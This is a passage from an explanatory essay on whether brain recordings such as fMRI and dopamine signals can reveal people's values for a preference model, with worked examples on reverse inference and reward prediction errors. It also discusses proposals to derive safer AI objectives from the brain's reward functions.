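Even if the brain does compute values, researchers have to find them in noisy data. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Tom Schonberg and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI dataset, recorded from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about how areas such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond to gains and losses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The great majority of teams agreed on four of the hypotheses. On each of the other five, between 21% and 37% of teams reported an effect.

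The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest, because many produced similar maps of brain activity and differed mainly over the threshold for a significant result. A builder who used the whole map could avoid some of that disagreement. But a single published claim, such as that a certain region responds to losses, might depend on one team's choice of software settings.

Individual scores are also unstable. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments that had scanned people more than once during the same task. The average reliability was about 0.4, where 1 means perfectly repeatable differences between people. A builder therefore couldn't label someone as unusually sensitive to reward from a single scan. Because this result concerns differences between people, it doesn't rule out comparing one person's responses to a donut and an apple within a session. The snack experiment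 did this with limited success.

### From a value to the process behind a choice

Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which Russell Poldrack named *reverse inference* in 2006, is weak whenever the region is also active for other reasons. For example, strong activity in a woman's ventral striatum as she buys a donut is weak evidence that she is acting on a craving. Cravings activate the striatum, but so does looking forward to things that people fully endorse.

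Bayes' rule shows that activity in a brain region can be weak evidence that a choice was a lapse. Suppose one in five of a person's food choices is a lapse, and a region becomes active in 60% of lapses but only 30% of considered choices. Out of 100 choices, the region is active in 12 of the 20 lapses and 24 of the 80 considered choices. Only a third of the choices that activate the region are therefore lapses, even though it is twice as likely to be active in a lapse. Poldrack made a similar calculation from a database of published experiments, for a region known for its part in language. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that a task involved language, activity in the region raised that chance to only about 69%.

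Researchers can do better by training a computer to recognise a pattern across the whole brain, but the training needs labelled examples. A detector for lapses would need choices already labelled as lapses, and those labels might come from the person's regrets the next morning or a doctor's view of her diet. The detector would reproduce any errors in the labels, so it could be no more authoritative than the regrets or the doctor.

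Recordings may be better suited to separating two sources of randomness in choices. If a woman picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, her valuation of them may have changed, or she may have valued tea more on both days and slipped on Tuesday. Webb and colleagues point out that only the slip is clearly an error by her own standards. Measurements at several stages of the decision could in principle show where the variation arises. Webb and colleagues cite studies of perception suggesting that less than 10% of the randomness in choices arises after the brain has evaluated what it perceives. If that were true of preferences, a builder who treated all inconsistency as slips would usually be wrong.

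But a person doesn't always endorse a change in how she values something. A craving may raise the value her brain assigns to a donut, just as a good review of the bakery would. Knowing whether the change occurred before or after the valuation stage wouldn't distinguish the craving from the review.

### From a process to what a person would endorse

Even with a perfect scanner that measured exactly how strongly each option attracts a person and how much she enjoys it, a builder would still need a normative assumption to infer what she values on reflection. For example, the builder would need one to discount a gambler's bets because she is drawn to slot machines she doesn't enjoy.

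Douglas Bernheim, one of the economists behind the snack experiment, had earlier reviewed the field in *Neuroeconomics: A Sober (but Hopeful) Appraisal* (2008). Drawing partly on Bernheim, Zhu (2025) argues in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* that we can use neural data to assess a person's welfare only if we have a model of how she decides and have stated and defended a standard of welfare. Zhu's paper is a theoretical preprint by an undergraduate, but the argument is sound and applies equally to a preference model. Zhu also warns that the prestige of brain images could help people present a disputed judgement as a scientific finding. For example, an official who wanted to tax sugar might say that donuts "hijack" the reward system, which sounds more objective than saying that people shouldn't eat so many.

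Finding a brain signal for endorsement itself would not fully avoid this problem, because the signal could be trusted only as far as the statements used to identify it. Suppose neuroscientists found activity that appeared whenever people sincerely said, after calm thought, that something was worth doing. If that signal later conflicted with a woman's calm statement, a builder would have no general reason to believe the signal over the statement. The signal might help in special cases, such as when she is speaking under pressure from her family. Even then, the builder would be using her brain activity to estimate what she would say in private, and might do better to arrange a private conversation.

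A more modest use of recordings is to show what a person noticed. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for setting aside unreliable choices requires evidence about how someone made each choice. If a shopper's eye movements and brain activity showed that she never registered a warning label, she very likely chose without knowing about the risk. Few people would dispute that such a choice is a poor guide to how much she cares about it. An eye tracker alone would probably be enough, and it would cost much less than recording brain activity.

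### Inferring the brain's reward functions

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether scientists could work out the brain's reward functions and use them to give AI systems safer objectives. Its best example is a young songbird learning to sing. The bird's dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song sounds better than expected and pause when it sounds worse. The evaluation comes from other brain areas, which help the bird remember an adult tutor's song. The bird gets no food for singing well, so an observer who looked only for outside rewards would miss what it is trying to do.

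Mineault and colleagues consider three approaches. Researchers could trace the circuits that feed into dopamine neurons, which for now would mean working with flies and mice. They could apply inverse reinforcement learning to behaviour and brain recordings together. Or they could work backwards from dopamine signals, using the common assumption that these signals encode the prediction error, *r* − *Q*.

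An observer who knew both the error and the stored value *Q* could add them to find the reward, without assuming that the animal chooses well, an assumption that is one of the main weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning. But *Q* is hidden too. A rat with a learning rate of 0.1 that has earned 30 rewards of 1 from a lever has a stored value of about 0.96, so the next reward produces an error of about 0.04. A rat that had never pressed the lever would produce the same error if it received a reward of only 0.04. The errors would match on every later press, because both would shrink by a tenth each time.

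Withholding the reward would distinguish the two rats. The experienced rat would show an error of about −0.96 and the new one an error of 0. This is an advantage over watching behaviour alone, but it requires an experiment, and withholding a friend's affection from someone to measure their dopamine response would be neither practical nor ethical.

Dopamine signals are also more varied than the formula assumes. Mineault and colleagues caution that the signals differ between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. Later research strengthened this warning when Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine movement signal in mice. Anyone who mistook it for a reward prediction error would infer that mice find unfamiliar movements rewarding.

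*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes other obstacles. Different reward functions may fit the same recordings, and human rewards depend on context and bodily needs. Inverse reinforcement learning works well only on small problems, and few researchers have combined it with brain data. Most human scanning experiments also use simple gambling games, which reveal little about affection or parental care.

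Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose proposal Mineault and colleagues summarise, would start from built-in drives. He estimates that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies relatively simple innate signals from which all human goals ultimately develop. Byrnes suggests that researchers find the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, make "some edits", and build them into AI systems.

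The edits matter because people are born with a capacity for spite as well as sympathy, and no recording shows which to leave out. Byrnes aims to give an AI decent motives of its own, which is different from learning what a particular person values. Two sisters could share nearly all their innate drives and still disagree, after long thought, about religion, children and how much to give to charity. A complete account of those drives would help explain how each sister came to care about such things, but someone would still have to ask them what they had concluded.

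### What a model builder can use

Neuroscience is most useful to a builder when choosing which equations to fit, before any data on a particular person comes in. Averages over many people are enough for this choice, so the poor reliability of individual scans does less harm. The scans of dieters suggested a model in which taste and health contribute to one value with adjustable weights. Palminteri's result suggests that people may remember how an option compared with the others offered alongside it, rather than what it was worth. A builder could add a term for this and check whether it improves predictions when familiar options appear in new combinations.

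Recordings can also count against a model that fits behaviour well. Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the striatum followed delayed rewards as well as immediate ones, which contradicted the idea that it values only immediate rewards. That idea had been a reasonable explanation of people's impatience, and choices alone could not have ruled it out. Rejecting a model of the brain doesn't always mean rejecting its equation, though. A formula with two sets of values may still predict a dieter's lunches even if the two sets don't correspond to separate parts of her brain.

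Finally, brain research can identify situations in which choices are likely to mislead, and a builder can use these findings without scanning anyone. Some patients on dopamine drugs have gambled compulsively, which is a good reason to treat a sudden rise in betting after a new prescription for such a drug as a warning. A patient starting the drug could tell a betting site in advance what limit she wants and whom to contact if she tries to raise it.
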